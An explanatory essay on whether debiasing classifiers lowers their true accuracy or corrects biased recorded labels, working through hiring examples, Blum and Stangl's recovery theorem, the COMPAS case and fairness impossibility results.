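# Does Debiasing a Model Distort Its Accuracy or Correct Biased Labels?

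## What do "accuracy", "biased labels" and "debiasing" mean?

Banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to predict whether a person will repay a loan, fall ill or commit a crime, and developers sometimes adjust these models so that demographic groups get more similar results. Some people think this adjustment makes an accurate model less accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) leans toward this view in its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Others think the adjustment corrects problems caused by bad data. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents low-income clients, replied in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that removing bias makes AI systems "more accurate, not less". Both sides appeal to accuracy, and much of their disagreement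 is about what a model's predictions should match.

### How a model learns from records

Most of the models are classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes such as "approve" and "reject". To build one, a developer gathers past cases. Each case has features, the facts known about the person at the time of the decision (income, age, past illnesses), and a label, the outcome someone recorded. The classifier turns the features into a score between 0 and 1, which the developer reads as a probability. Training adjusts the numbers inside the classifier to make its output match the labels as closely as possible, which researchers call empirical risk minimization. A threshold then converts scores into decisions. The right threshold is 0.5 for a user who only wants as few errors as possible.

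The developer keeps some cases out of training to test the classifier. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, for instance, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used 80 percent of their income and credit data for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for the final test. Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the classifier's output matches the label. The test labels normally come from the same files as the training labels, so if a hospital under-diagnosed one group of patients, diagnoses will be missing from both. A test on held-out cases will expose a model that has merely memorized its training data, but not an error that runs through all the records. Ceccon and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the original labels as correct and adding errors only to the training and validation data. A bank or a hospital has no separate set of error-free labels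 to test against.

So the word "label" covers two things that need separate names. The target is the outcome that the user wants to predict: illness, repayment, offending. The recorded label is the value in the data. Sometimes they coincide. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give lending as a case where the recorded outcome, failure to pay, is exactly the event of interest. Often they do not, and the recorded label is then a proxy, a stand-in for a target that it does not measure directly. Arrest is a proxy for criminal behaviour, the example that Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) use in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. (The literature has another use of the word: Ceccon and colleagues call a feature a proxy when it gives away a person's group, as a first name can give away gender. The two uses have little to do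 with each other.)

There are likewise two kinds of accuracy. Recorded accuracy is the share of predictions that match the recorded labels, and true accuracy is the share that match the target. Anyone with the data can compute recorded accuracy, but computing true accuracy requires a better source of information about the target than the recorded labels.

### How the records go wrong

An imperfect proxy need not be an unfair one. If a clerk miscopies one file in ten at random, every group suffers alike. Label bias is error in the recorded label that differs systematically between groups. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, offer a criterion for proxies that arise after the target, as an arrest follows an offence: take people with the same true outcome and ask whether the recorded label still depends on their group. Write Y for the target, R for the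 recorded label and G for the group. The label passes if

P(R = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(R = 1 | Y = y, G = B)

for y = 0 and for y = 1. Ceccon and colleagues put a number on the one-sided failure that worries people most. Their "flip factor" is P(R = 0 | Y = 1, G = B), the share of truly positive people in the disadvantaged group whom the records list as negative.

*Don't Throw it Away!*, a 2022 paper on learning from unlabelled data, uses a different definition, counting a recorded label as biased whenever it depends on group at all. That definition makes sense only if, as the paper assumes, the fair target does not depend on group, so that all groups have the same base rate (the share of a group that has the outcome). Where base rates really differ, even perfectly accurate records would depend on group, and the definition would wrongly count them as biased. A good part of the dispute comes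 from the choice between these definitions.

Feature bias is error in a model's inputs, rather than its labels, that differs by group. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of a lender that measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, which underrates women who took maternity leave. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a black man and a white man who have sold drugs equally often, but police have arrested the black man more. A model that treats past arrests as past sales will overrate the black man's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider feature bias easier to fix than label bias, provided the labels are accurate. The developer can tell the model which group each person belongs to, and the model will learn from the labels that an arrest indicates less risk in one group than in the other. This doesn't work with biased labels because the model has no accurate labels to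 learn from, and Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning.

Records can also mislead by omission. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court never sees what detained defendants would have done if released. Researchers call labels selective when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes get recorded. Even if every recorded label is correct, the recorded cases may not represent the whole population. A common remedy is to weight each recorded case by the inverse of its chance of being recorded, but *Don't Throw it Away!* warns that the results become erratic when that chance is small.

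### What debiasing changes

Debiasing is any change to data, training or outputs that aims to reduce differences between groups. Changes to the data are made before the model is trained. For example, Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that true, unbiased labels underlie the recorded ones, and they give some training cases more weight than others to approximate those true labels. They leave the recorded labels unchanged, citing the legal risk that a court might regard altered labels or features as training on "falsified" data. A change to training usually adds a fairness constraint, which requires some rate to be equal across groups. The training procedure then looks for the model with the fewest errors among those that satisfy the constraint. A change to outputs keeps the model's scores but adjusts the decisions based on them, for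 example by setting a different threshold for each group.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, define the three constraints that come up most often. For a classifier that approves or rejects, demographic parity requires that it approve the same share of each group:

P(approve | A) = P(approve | B).

Equal opportunity requires the same of the people whose label is positive:

P(approve | positive, A) = P(approve | positive, B).

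Equalized odds adds a requirement to equal opportunity: the classifier must also approve the same share of each group's negatives, so that false positive rates match as well. Both constraints depend on the label, and in practice the developer checks them against the recorded label, which may contain mistakes. Demographic parity doesn't use the label. As one might expect, *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022), a study of how data errors affect these constraints, found demographic parity robust to mislabelling of the disadvantaged group. In general, none of the constraints it examined was robust to errors in the features.

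Calibration is a property of scores, whereas the three constraints apply to decisions. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a risk of 30 percent, about 30 percent have the outcome. It is calibrated by group if this holds within each group, so that white applicants and black applicants given a 10 percent chance of default both default at about that rate. Ordinary training tends to produce calibration by group without a constraint that requires it. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that, with a flexible enough model, plenty of data, and features from which the group can be roughly inferred, a model whose error is close to the lowest possible must also be close to calibrated for each group. But the model is calibrated to the recorded label. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) proves that enforcing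 equal calibration on label-biased data necessarily leaves the groups miscalibrated with respect to the true labels.

### One dataset, two readings

A hypothetical company screens 1,000 job applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, 500 people are qualified, and the features include a skills test that all of them pass and everyone else fails. The recorded labels are ratings by past managers, who rated Group A correctly but rated 300 of the 500 qualified people in Group B as unqualified. The flip factor is therefore 0.6, and Group B's base rate is 20 percent in the labels, although the true rate is 50 percent. Blum and Stangl study a general version of this set-up.

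In Group A, everyone who passed the test has a positive label, and the classifier learns to approve them all. In Group B, 500 people passed the test, of whom 200 have positive labels and 300 have negative ones. No feature separates the 200 from the 300, so the best score the classifier can give each of them is 40 percent. That is below the threshold, so it rejects them along with the 500 who failed the test, and nobody in Group B is approved.

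This model agrees with all 1,000 labels in Group A and 800 of the 1,000 in Group B, so its accuracy on the records is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90 percent. Its true accuracy is only 1,500 out of 2,000, or 75 percent, because it is right about everyone in Group A but wrong about half of Group B. The correct model approves everyone who passed the test in both groups, so its true accuracy is 100 percent. It scores only 85 percent on the records, because it disagrees with the labels of the 300 qualified people whom managers marked down, so a developer who picks the model that scores higher on the records will pick the less accurate one.

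*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues) makes the same point about hiring and age. A classifier that prefers younger applicants may appear more accurate because it better reproduces the biased decisions of the people who supplied the labels. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) criticizes researchers for accounting for label bias when they design fair models but ignoring it when they evaluate them. *Fair Learning with Biased Labels* (Liou, 2026) traces part of the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy to confusing the observed labels with what they are meant to measure.

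The result in this example depends on how many labels are wrong and how well the features predict the true labels. If the managers had marked down 200 qualified people instead of 300, then 300 of the 500 test-passers in Group B would have positive labels, the score would be 60 percent, and the classifier would approve them all. It would have learned the correct rule from biased records. With perfect features, the classifier learns the wrong rule only when more than half of the qualified people in Group B are marked down. With worse features, a smaller share is enough. In Blum and Stangl's model, the best rule is wrong in a share η of cases, and each true positive in Group B is flipped to negative with probability ν. Most people in Group B whom the best rule would approve have negative labels once (1 − η)(1 − ν) falls below one half. If η is 20 percent, this happens when the flip rate exceeds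 37.5 percent.

The other is that the classifier can tell the groups apart. If it cannot, it sees 1,000 test-passers, 700 of them with positive labels, and approves everyone, so Group A's labels keep Group B from being rejected. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports a similar experiment. For each pairing of dataset and patient attribute, the researchers relabelled a random 25 percent of the positive cases in one patient group as negative, trained ten models on the corrupted labels and ten on the clean ones, and tested them all on clean labels. The mislabelled group mostly lost little accuracy where the images revealed little about the patient's group, and it lost more the more clearly the images revealed it.

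Now suppose the managers' ratings were correct, with the company's data on the 2,000 people unchanged. The skills test then works perfectly for Group A but poorly for Group B, where only 200 of the 500 test-passers are qualified and nothing in the features shows which. A model that approves Group A's test-passers and rejects all of Group B is right about 90 percent of the 2,000 people, and this is its true accuracy as well as its measured accuracy. Also approving the 500 test-passers in Group B would correct 200 decisions but make 300 others wrong, lowering true accuracy by 5 points to 85 percent.

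| Model | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy if the managers misrated 300 people | True accuracy if the managers were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all of Group B | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Approves Group B's test-passers | 85% | 100% | 85% |

The Bayes-optimal classifier is the rule that makes the fewest errors possible with the available features. It approves Group B's test-passers if the managers erred, but if they did not, it rejects the entire group, including 200 qualified people whom it cannot identify. Rejecting them all may be a poor way to run a company, because accuracy gives a missed good hire and a mistaken bad hire the same weight. By Corbett-Davies and Goel's cost-benefit reasoning, a company that gains more than one and a half times as much from a good hire as it loses on a bad one should approve people with a 40 percent chance of being qualified. It would still lose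 5 points of accuracy, but it would have a reason to accept the loss.

The developer can turn the rejecting model into the approving one by counting Group B's 200 positive records four times, so that positives make up half of the group's total weight, as they do in Group A; by imposing demographic parity or equal opportunity during training; or by lowering Group B's threshold to just under 40 percent. These steps are the same whether or not the managers were right, but true accuracy rises from 75 to 100 percent if they were wrong and drops from 90 to 85 percent if they were right. Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity can recover the correct classifier from biased data, under conditions that include equal base rates. Equalized odds, by contrast, rules out the approving model, because its false positive rate on the records is zero in Group A and 37.5 percent (300 out of 800) in Group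 B. If the managers misrated those 300 people, the model would violate equalized odds even though it makes no mistakes.

The 2,000 rows can't show which story is true. A score of 40 percent may mean that the ratings are unreliable or that the test is uninformative. *How to be fair?* (2024) observes that predictions become less certain as label bias increases, but also when the features are poor. Blum and Stangl note a similar ambiguity in their own equations. One can treat the best rule's answer as correct and departures from it as noise, or treat the departures as the truth and the rule as the best guess the features permit. Checking calibration does not help, since 40 percent of Group B's test-passers have positive labels in either case. A million more rows from the same managers would only make the 40 percent estimate more precise.

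The missing information has to come from outside the records. Sariola and colleagues point out that we can't tell from ordinary hiring data what the callback rates for younger and older applicants should be, because one group may really be better qualified. They used an audit study instead, in which researchers had sent employers fictitious résumés of comparable quality and varied the applicant's age. The callback rates in that study should be equal because the researchers made the younger and older applicants equally qualified.

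## When does a fairness constraint reduce true accuracy?

If the recorded labels are right, recorded accuracy is the same as true accuracy, and a fairness constraint can't improve on the Bayes-optimal classifier, which by definition makes the fewest errors. If that classifier doesn't satisfy the constraint, the developer has to replace it with a less accurate one. How much accuracy is lost depends on whose decisions have to change.

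### Why the most accurate rule has one threshold

If 100 loan applicants each have a 70 percent chance of repaying, a lender that approves them all makes about 70 correct decisions, and a lender that rejects them all makes about 30. For applicants with a 45 percent chance, rejection is correct more often, whichever group they belong to. A lender therefore makes the most correct decisions by approving everyone above 50 percent and rejecting everyone below. Knowing an applicant's group may help the lender estimate the probability, but once it has the best estimate, the group is no reason to change the threshold.

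Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove a general version of this for courts that decide whom to detain before trial. Let p be the chance that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, let d be 1 if the court detains the defendant and 0 if not, and let c be the cost of one detention, measured in crimes prevented. The value of a decision rule is the average, over all defendants, of

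d × (p − c).

Detaining someone raises this average when p is above c and lowers it when p is below c, so the best rule detains everyone whose p is above c, whatever their group. When c is 0.5, this rule is also the most accurate one.

Under demographic parity, or under a requirement of equal false positive rates, the best rule that satisfies the constraint still uses risk thresholds, but generally a different one for each group. A court might detain white defendants above 10 percent risk and black defendants above 20 percent. If c, the threshold it would use without the constraint, is 15 percent, the court now detains white defendants between 10 and 15 percent, whom it would otherwise release, and releases black defendants between 15 and 20 percent, whom it would otherwise detain. By the court's own standard, each of these changes makes its decisions worse. If the group thresholds happened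 to coincide, the constraint would not make decisions worse, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues think an exact match is unlikely.

Two groups with the same average risk can have different detention rates under the same threshold. If everyone in one group has a 20 percent risk, while half of the other group has a 5 percent risk and half has a 35 percent risk, both groups average 20 percent. With a detention threshold of 30 percent, nobody in the first group is detained, but half of the second group is.

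### What each changed decision costs

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derive a formula for the loss of accuracy. When both kinds of error count equally, changing the most accurate decision about a person whose probability of the outcome is p loses, on average, |2p − 1| correct decisions. The loss is zero when p is 50 percent and rises steadily on either side.

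For example, a company screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and its scores are correct. It approves everyone above 50 percent, which means 600 people in Group A and 400 in Group B. To equalize the selection rates with the fewest errors, it turns away the 100 approved people in A who are closest to the threshold, with an average chance of 55 percent, and accepts the 100 closest in B, with an average chance of 45 percent. The company used to be right about 55 of each hundred and is now right about 45 of each. It has lost 20 correct decisions in 2,000, or 1 point of accuracy. (The same formula accounts for the 5 points lost in the earlier example with correct ratings: 500 people at 0.2 correct decisions each.)

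If the groups start further apart, the company has to reach people further from the threshold. Suppose that each group has 100 people in every ten-point band of probability near the threshold:

| Initial gap in selection rates | Average chance of the last people moved (A and B) | Correct decisions lost in the last step | Total loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 55% and 45% | 20 | 1 point |
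| 40 points | 65% and 35% | 60 | 4 points |
| 60 points | 75% and 25% | 100 | 9 points |

Closing a gap three times as wide reduces accuracy by nine times as much. By the same calculation, a company starting with a gap of 60 points would lose 1 point of accuracy closing the first third of it and 5 points closing the last third. Menon and Williamson prove that the curve has this general shape when fairness is measured by the difference in selection rates: each further step toward equality reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. They also find that a constraint has less effect when the features reveal little about a person's group.

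*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) reports the same pattern on four standard datasets covering income, reoffending, health care and credit. As the researchers put more weight on fairness during training, accuracy stayed fairly stable at first, then dropped visibly. Studies of this kind usually report an "accuracy cost", which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) defines as the original model's accuracy minus the constrained model's. This difference is a loss of true accuracy only if the labels are sound.

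### The cost in Broward County

Courts in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. The news organization ProPublica compiled the scores and the defendants' later arrests, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the records of 3,377 black and white defendants to estimate how fairness constraints would affect violent crime there. They trained their own model to predict re-arrest for a violent crime within two years. They left race out, and adding it did not improve the predictions. Then they searched for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30 percent of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk.

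With a single threshold, the court would detain 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32 percent of the black defendants and 14 percent of the white ones. Each constraint removes one of these disparities at a price:

| Constraint | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
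|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The court detains 300 of every 1,000 defendants. Under demographic parity, about 51 of those 300 would be people whom the single threshold releases, and the same number of higher-risk people would go free in their place. The 9 percent figure is a relative increase in violent crime, not a 9-point drop in accuracy. The calculation also treats all violent crimes as equally serious, ignores any long-term effects of detention and uses re-arrest to measure crime. That last assumption matters a great deal in criminal justice, but if one accepts it, the constraint does considerable harm.

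### When base rates differ

ProPublica criticized COMPAS because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Supporters of the tool replied that its scores were calibrated. Among defendants who scored seven, 61 percent of black defendants and 60 percent of white defendants were arrested again. Both observations were correct, and two proofs from 2016 and 2017 show how both can be true at once.

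Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from an identity that holds for any classifier. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

In the Broward data, the base rate was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Suppose high-risk ratings are correct 60 percent of the time in both groups, and the tool misses 40 percent of reoffenders in both. The false positive rate must then be 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. To equalize the false positive rates, the developer has to let one of the other two rates differ between the groups.

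Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result about scores. They consider three requirements: the scores are calibrated in each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't have it. Call the first average y and the second x. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people who have the outcome, which means that

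p × y + (1 − p) × x = p.

If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation can hold for two different values of p only when y is 1 and x is 0. So the three requirements are compatible only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Relaxing the requirements a little does not help much, because scores can nearly meet all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

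These results show a conflict between definitions of fairness, but they don't prove that fairness reduces accuracy. When base rates are equal, a developer can meet all three requirements by giving everyone the same useless score. The results also don't settle which requirement to drop, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. Some requirements can still be combined. *On Fairness and Calibration*, by Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, shows that calibration is compatible with one equal error rate, such as equal false negative rates. In both equations, p is the base rate in the recorded labels, so neither proof can establish that the groups really differ.

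Some combinations of fairness constraints destroy accuracy. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if base rates are equal or the classifier is random. Suppose a company satisfies equalized odds by approving the same share t of qualified people and the same share f of unqualified people in both groups. Its approval rate in each group is then p × t + (1 − p) × f, where p is the share of that group that is qualified. If p differs between the groups, their approval rates can be equal, as demographic parity requires, only if t equals f, which means that being qualified makes no difference to an applicant's chances.

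### Levelling down

A constraint that requires groups to be treated equally doesn't specify how well they should be treated. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving 60 percent of each group, or 10 percent, or nobody. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off. They are concerned with cases where this doesn't help the other group.

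In one hypothetical example, a tool that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among black patients than among white patients. The developer first reclassifies some uncertain black patients as high risk. The tool then catches more cancers and raises more false alarms, so accuracy falls, but a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. At some point, the harm from more false alarms outweighs the benefit of catching more cancers. If a gap remains, the developer can close it only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. Doctors will then miss more cancers among white patients without helping any black patients.

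Trying to preserve accuracy leads developers to level down. In the hiring example, the company could leave Group A alone and raise approvals in Group B from 400 to 600. But accepting those 200 extra people, who have an average chance of 40 percent, would lose 40 correct decisions, or 2 points of accuracy. Approving 500 people in each group would lose only 1 point. A training procedure that minimizes errors under demographic parity will therefore turn away 100 more people in Group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues also explain that changing the least certain decisions loses the least accuracy, and that both groups contain such decisions.

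When they ran tutorial examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, results improved for one group and got worse for the other. They also describe image recognition experiments by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most methods narrowed the gap between groups by finding fewer true cases in every group. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, looked for the same decline across groups in tabular data, the kind that banks and courts use. They tested eight debiasing methods on 44 tasks and instead found gains for the disadvantaged group and losses for the advantaged group. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose by a large amount in 22 to 88 percent of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 25 to 63 percent.

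Chen and colleagues then applied the best available method to the disadvantaged group only. That group gained, the advantaged group's results did not change, and overall accuracy was comparable to applying the method to everyone. The overall share of favourable decisions rose by only 0.01 on average. In these tasks, making one group worse off seems to have added very little accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which is to require a minimum rate for every group, such as a minimum share of cancers found, instead of equality. They also criticize reporting only the difference between groups, since the gap can narrow while results worsen for both. Neither remedy is much use when places are limited. If a program can take only 500 people, admitting more from one group means admitting fewer from another.

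### Why the cost is sometimes negligible

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied programs with limited places and found that making models fairer reduced accuracy very little. Three of their four cases came from work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a crowdfunding site for teachers.

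| Program | Outcome predicted | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Serious violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | Student does not return next year | 25% | 10,000 | Students too old for their grade, and others |
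| School crowdfunding, United States | Project not fully funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 | Schools with more and less poverty |

They measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected people (or buildings, or projects) that had the outcome. When the number of places is fixed, the list with the highest precision also has the highest accuracy. They measured fairness by recall, the share of those with the outcome that the program reached. For each case they trained many models on past data, used a later period to find group thresholds that equalized recall, and tested the result on an even later period. The last step matters because thresholds that equalize recall in one year may not do so in the next.

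Before the adjustment, every case showed a sizeable disparity. In the Kansas data, recall was 50 percent higher for white people, and the disparity among students in El Salvador reached 250 percent. The adjustment substantially reduced these disparities, and precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four cases, or at most five people on a list of 500. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.47 and 0.84. That alone is weak evidence that the adjustment had no effect on precision, because the researchers had only five to ten test periods per case and could have missed a small effect. The small size of the changes is more persuasive. In Kansas, the adjustment also preserved precision when the researchers made the list longer or shorter.

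This is consistent with the single-threshold argument, which implies some loss of accuracy but sets no minimum. If an outreach program drops 50 people with a 52 percent chance of a jail booking and adds 50 with a 50 percent chance, it reaches on average one fewer person who needs it. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why the swaps in their cases reduced accuracy so little. The lists were short compared with the population (in El Salvador, 10,000 places for about 300,000 students a year), so there were many true cases just below the cut-off as well as just above it, and a small shift in the thresholds was enough to equalize recall. The models may also have predicted about equally well for each group. The researchers did not test either explanation. They expect larger losses where a program selects a larger share of people, or where the features predict much worse for one group than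 for another. The Broward estimates, in which 30 percent of defendants are detained, are closer to the first of these conditions.

Other recent results fall in between. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) compared ordinary and constrained models on five datasets and found that accuracy was the same on two and differed by up to 6 percentage points on the other three. It concludes that accuracy "remains stable", which is generous, since a loss of 6 points would mean 120 more wrong decisions in 2,000.

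A developer can also improve accuracy and fairness together when a model is well short of the best that the available data allow. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a hypothetical official who detains everyone with a risk above 30 percent. In both racial groups, 20 percent of defendants reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores the same information about white defendants and gives them all 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the official detains no white defendants. If the official used prior arrests for both groups, the decisions would follow the 30 percent rule more closely and the racial gap would narrow.

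Property tax is a real example. Local officials in the United States tax each home on their estimate of its value. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) compared these estimates with the prices in 26 million sales, a much better label than most fields have. Assessors who know little about individual homes tend to estimate values too close to the local average, which overtaxes cheap homes and undertaxes expensive ones. Better information reduces both errors. Giving a simple model more facts about each property significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. Adding neighbourhood census data to existing assessments significantly changed both in 238 counties, and both improved in 229 of them.

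Fairness here means that owners of cheap and expensive homes pay the same proportion of their home's value in tax, and nobody imposed a constraint to achieve it. The study is therefore evidence about better data, and it doesn't measure how much accuracy a constraint would lose. More accurate assessments are not always fairer. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal can correct a real error and still make the tax less fair overall, because the errors on cheap homes remain. Smith and colleagues caution that trade-offs between accuracy and fairness may be more common where assessors already make nearly the best use of their data.

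## When can a fairness constraint recover the right answer?

A fairness constraint can only lower accuracy if the training records are correct. But when they are wrong, the model that fits them best may be a poor one, and a constraint that rules it out can help. Blum and Stangl found conditions under which training on faulty records with a fairness constraint produces exactly the classifier that makes the fewest true errors. These conditions are idealized, and the dispute is mostly about how closely real data match them.

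### How the records go wrong

Suppose a company wants to approve qualified people from two groups, and Group B makes up a share r of the population. Each group has its own best rule, the Bayes-optimal classifier, and both rules approve the same share p of their group. The rules are not perfect. Each person independently has a chance η, below one half, of being the opposite of what the rule predicts. Someone the rule approves is therefore qualified with probability 1 − η, someone it rejects is qualified with probability η, and nobody falls in between. The base rate in either group is

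p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η,

which is the same for A and B because they share p and η.

Group A's records are accurate, but Group B's become biased in two steps. First, each qualified person stays in the data with probability β₊ and each unqualified person with probability β₋. Then a biased manager marks each remaining qualified person as unqualified with probability ν, the flip rate, but never marks an unqualified person as qualified.

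Leaving people out of the data can mislead a classifier even if every remaining label is correct. Suppose η and β₊ are both one third, as in one of Blum and Stangl's illustrations, and the best rule approves 900 people in Group B, of whom 600 are qualified and 300 are not. Only 200 of the qualified people stay in the data, so the 300 unqualified people outnumber them, and an unconstrained classifier rejects all 900. This could not happen if η were zero, because the best rule would approve only qualified people, and those who remained in the data would all have positive labels.

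### What the theorem says

Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity, checked on the faulty records, leads training back to the best rule if two inequalities hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The upper inequality requires positive labels to outnumber negative ones among everyone whom the best rule approves, with the groups weighted by size. In Group A, a share 1 − η of these people have positive labels and a share η have negative ones, so the positives lead by 1 − 2η. In Group B, the qualified people who remain in the data make up (1 − η)β₊, and after the flips their positive labels lead their negative ones by (1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν). The unqualified people who remain reduce that lead by ηβ₋. The lower inequality requires negative labels to outnumber positive ones among everyone whom the best rule rejects. The majority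 label in Group B can therefore be wrong, provided that Group A's accurate labels more than offset it.

The proof depends on equal opportunity, which requires a rule to approve the same share of qualified people in both groups and so makes the groups' labels count together in choosing a rule. Flips and omissions affect qualified people in Group B at random, so those who still have positive labels are a random sample of the group's qualified people. The best rule approves the same share of this sample as of the qualified people in Group A, so it satisfies equal opportunity even on the faulty records.

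The last step is to show that no worse rule can satisfy the constraint and fit the records better. A worse rule might reject some people whom the best rule approves and also approve some whom the best rule rejects. Blum and Stangl show that one can shrink both differences together while keeping the true positive rate fixed, and that this always lowers the number of recorded errors. That leaves only rules that reject too many people, or approve too many, by the same amount in both groups. The number of recorded errors changes linearly with that amount, so it is lowest either at the best rule or at the extreme of rejecting or approving everyone. The two inequalities are the conditions under which the best rule has fewer recorded errors than these extremes. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive the same inequalities another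 way and prove that they are necessary as well as sufficient.

If managers flip labels but nobody is missing, the lower inequality always holds and the upper one simplifies to

ν < (1 − 2η) / [2r(1 − η)].

Without a constraint, the flip rate has to stay below (1 − 2η) / [2(1 − η)], which is the 37.5 percent mentioned earlier for η = 20 percent. Equal opportunity divides that limit by r, Group B's share of the population. The limit rises to 75 percent if Group B is half the population. If Group B is only a quarter, any flip rate below 100 percent is low enough.

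### The hiring example again

In the earlier hiring example, each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 pass a perfect skills test, and managers have marked down 300 of the 500 qualified people in Group B. That makes r = 0.5, η = 0 and ν = 0.6, with nobody missing. The left side of the upper inequality is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.4.

Counting gives the same number. Of the 1,000 people who passed the test, 700 have positive labels and 300 have negative ones, a difference of 400 in 1,000. Everyone who failed the test has a negative label, so the lower inequality holds easily. Equal opportunity therefore selects the correct model, which approves everyone who passed. The company can now reject all of Group B only if it also rejects all of Group A, which would produce 700 recorded errors instead of 300.

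The result is different if Group B is much larger. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 applicants belong to Group A and 1,800 to Group B, with the same proportions in each group as before. Now 460 test-passers have positive labels and 540 have negative ones, so equal opportunity makes the company reject everybody, and its true accuracy is 50 percent. Without the constraint, it would have approved the 100 qualified people in Group A, and its true accuracy would have been 55 percent. The constraint corrected the records in the first company, but here it levels down, because it takes approval away from qualified people in Group A without helping anyone in Group B.

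In the original example, with groups of equal size, equal opportunity selects the same model even if the managers were right. In that case, true accuracy falls by 5 points. The theorem does not cover this case because the groups' true base rates differ.

The managers may also have been partly right. If w of the 300 low ratings were mistaken, Group B's test-passers include 200 + w qualified people and 300 − w unqualified ones. Approving them all, instead of rejecting them all, changes the number of correct decisions by

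(200 + w) − (300 − w) = 2w − 100.

The constraint leaves true accuracy unchanged if 50 of the low ratings, or one sixth, are mistaken. If more are mistaken, it raises true accuracy, even though Group B's true base rate might be only a little above 25 percent. Blum and Stangl's proof requires equal base rates, but a constraint can improve accuracy under much weaker conditions.

### Which constraints work on which errors

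Equalized odds rules out the correct model in the hiring example. If the company has to treat everyone with the same test result alike, it can satisfy equalized odds only by approving everyone or rejecting everyone. Rejecting everyone produces fewer recorded errors, so the company would do that, and its true accuracy would drop to 50 percent. If it can use a lottery, its best option is to approve everyone who passes the test and a random 37.5 percent of those in Group A who fail. It would then hire about 188 unqualified people from Group A to match a false positive rate in Group B that exists only in the records. Its true accuracy would be 91 percent, still better than the 75 percent it gets without a constraint.

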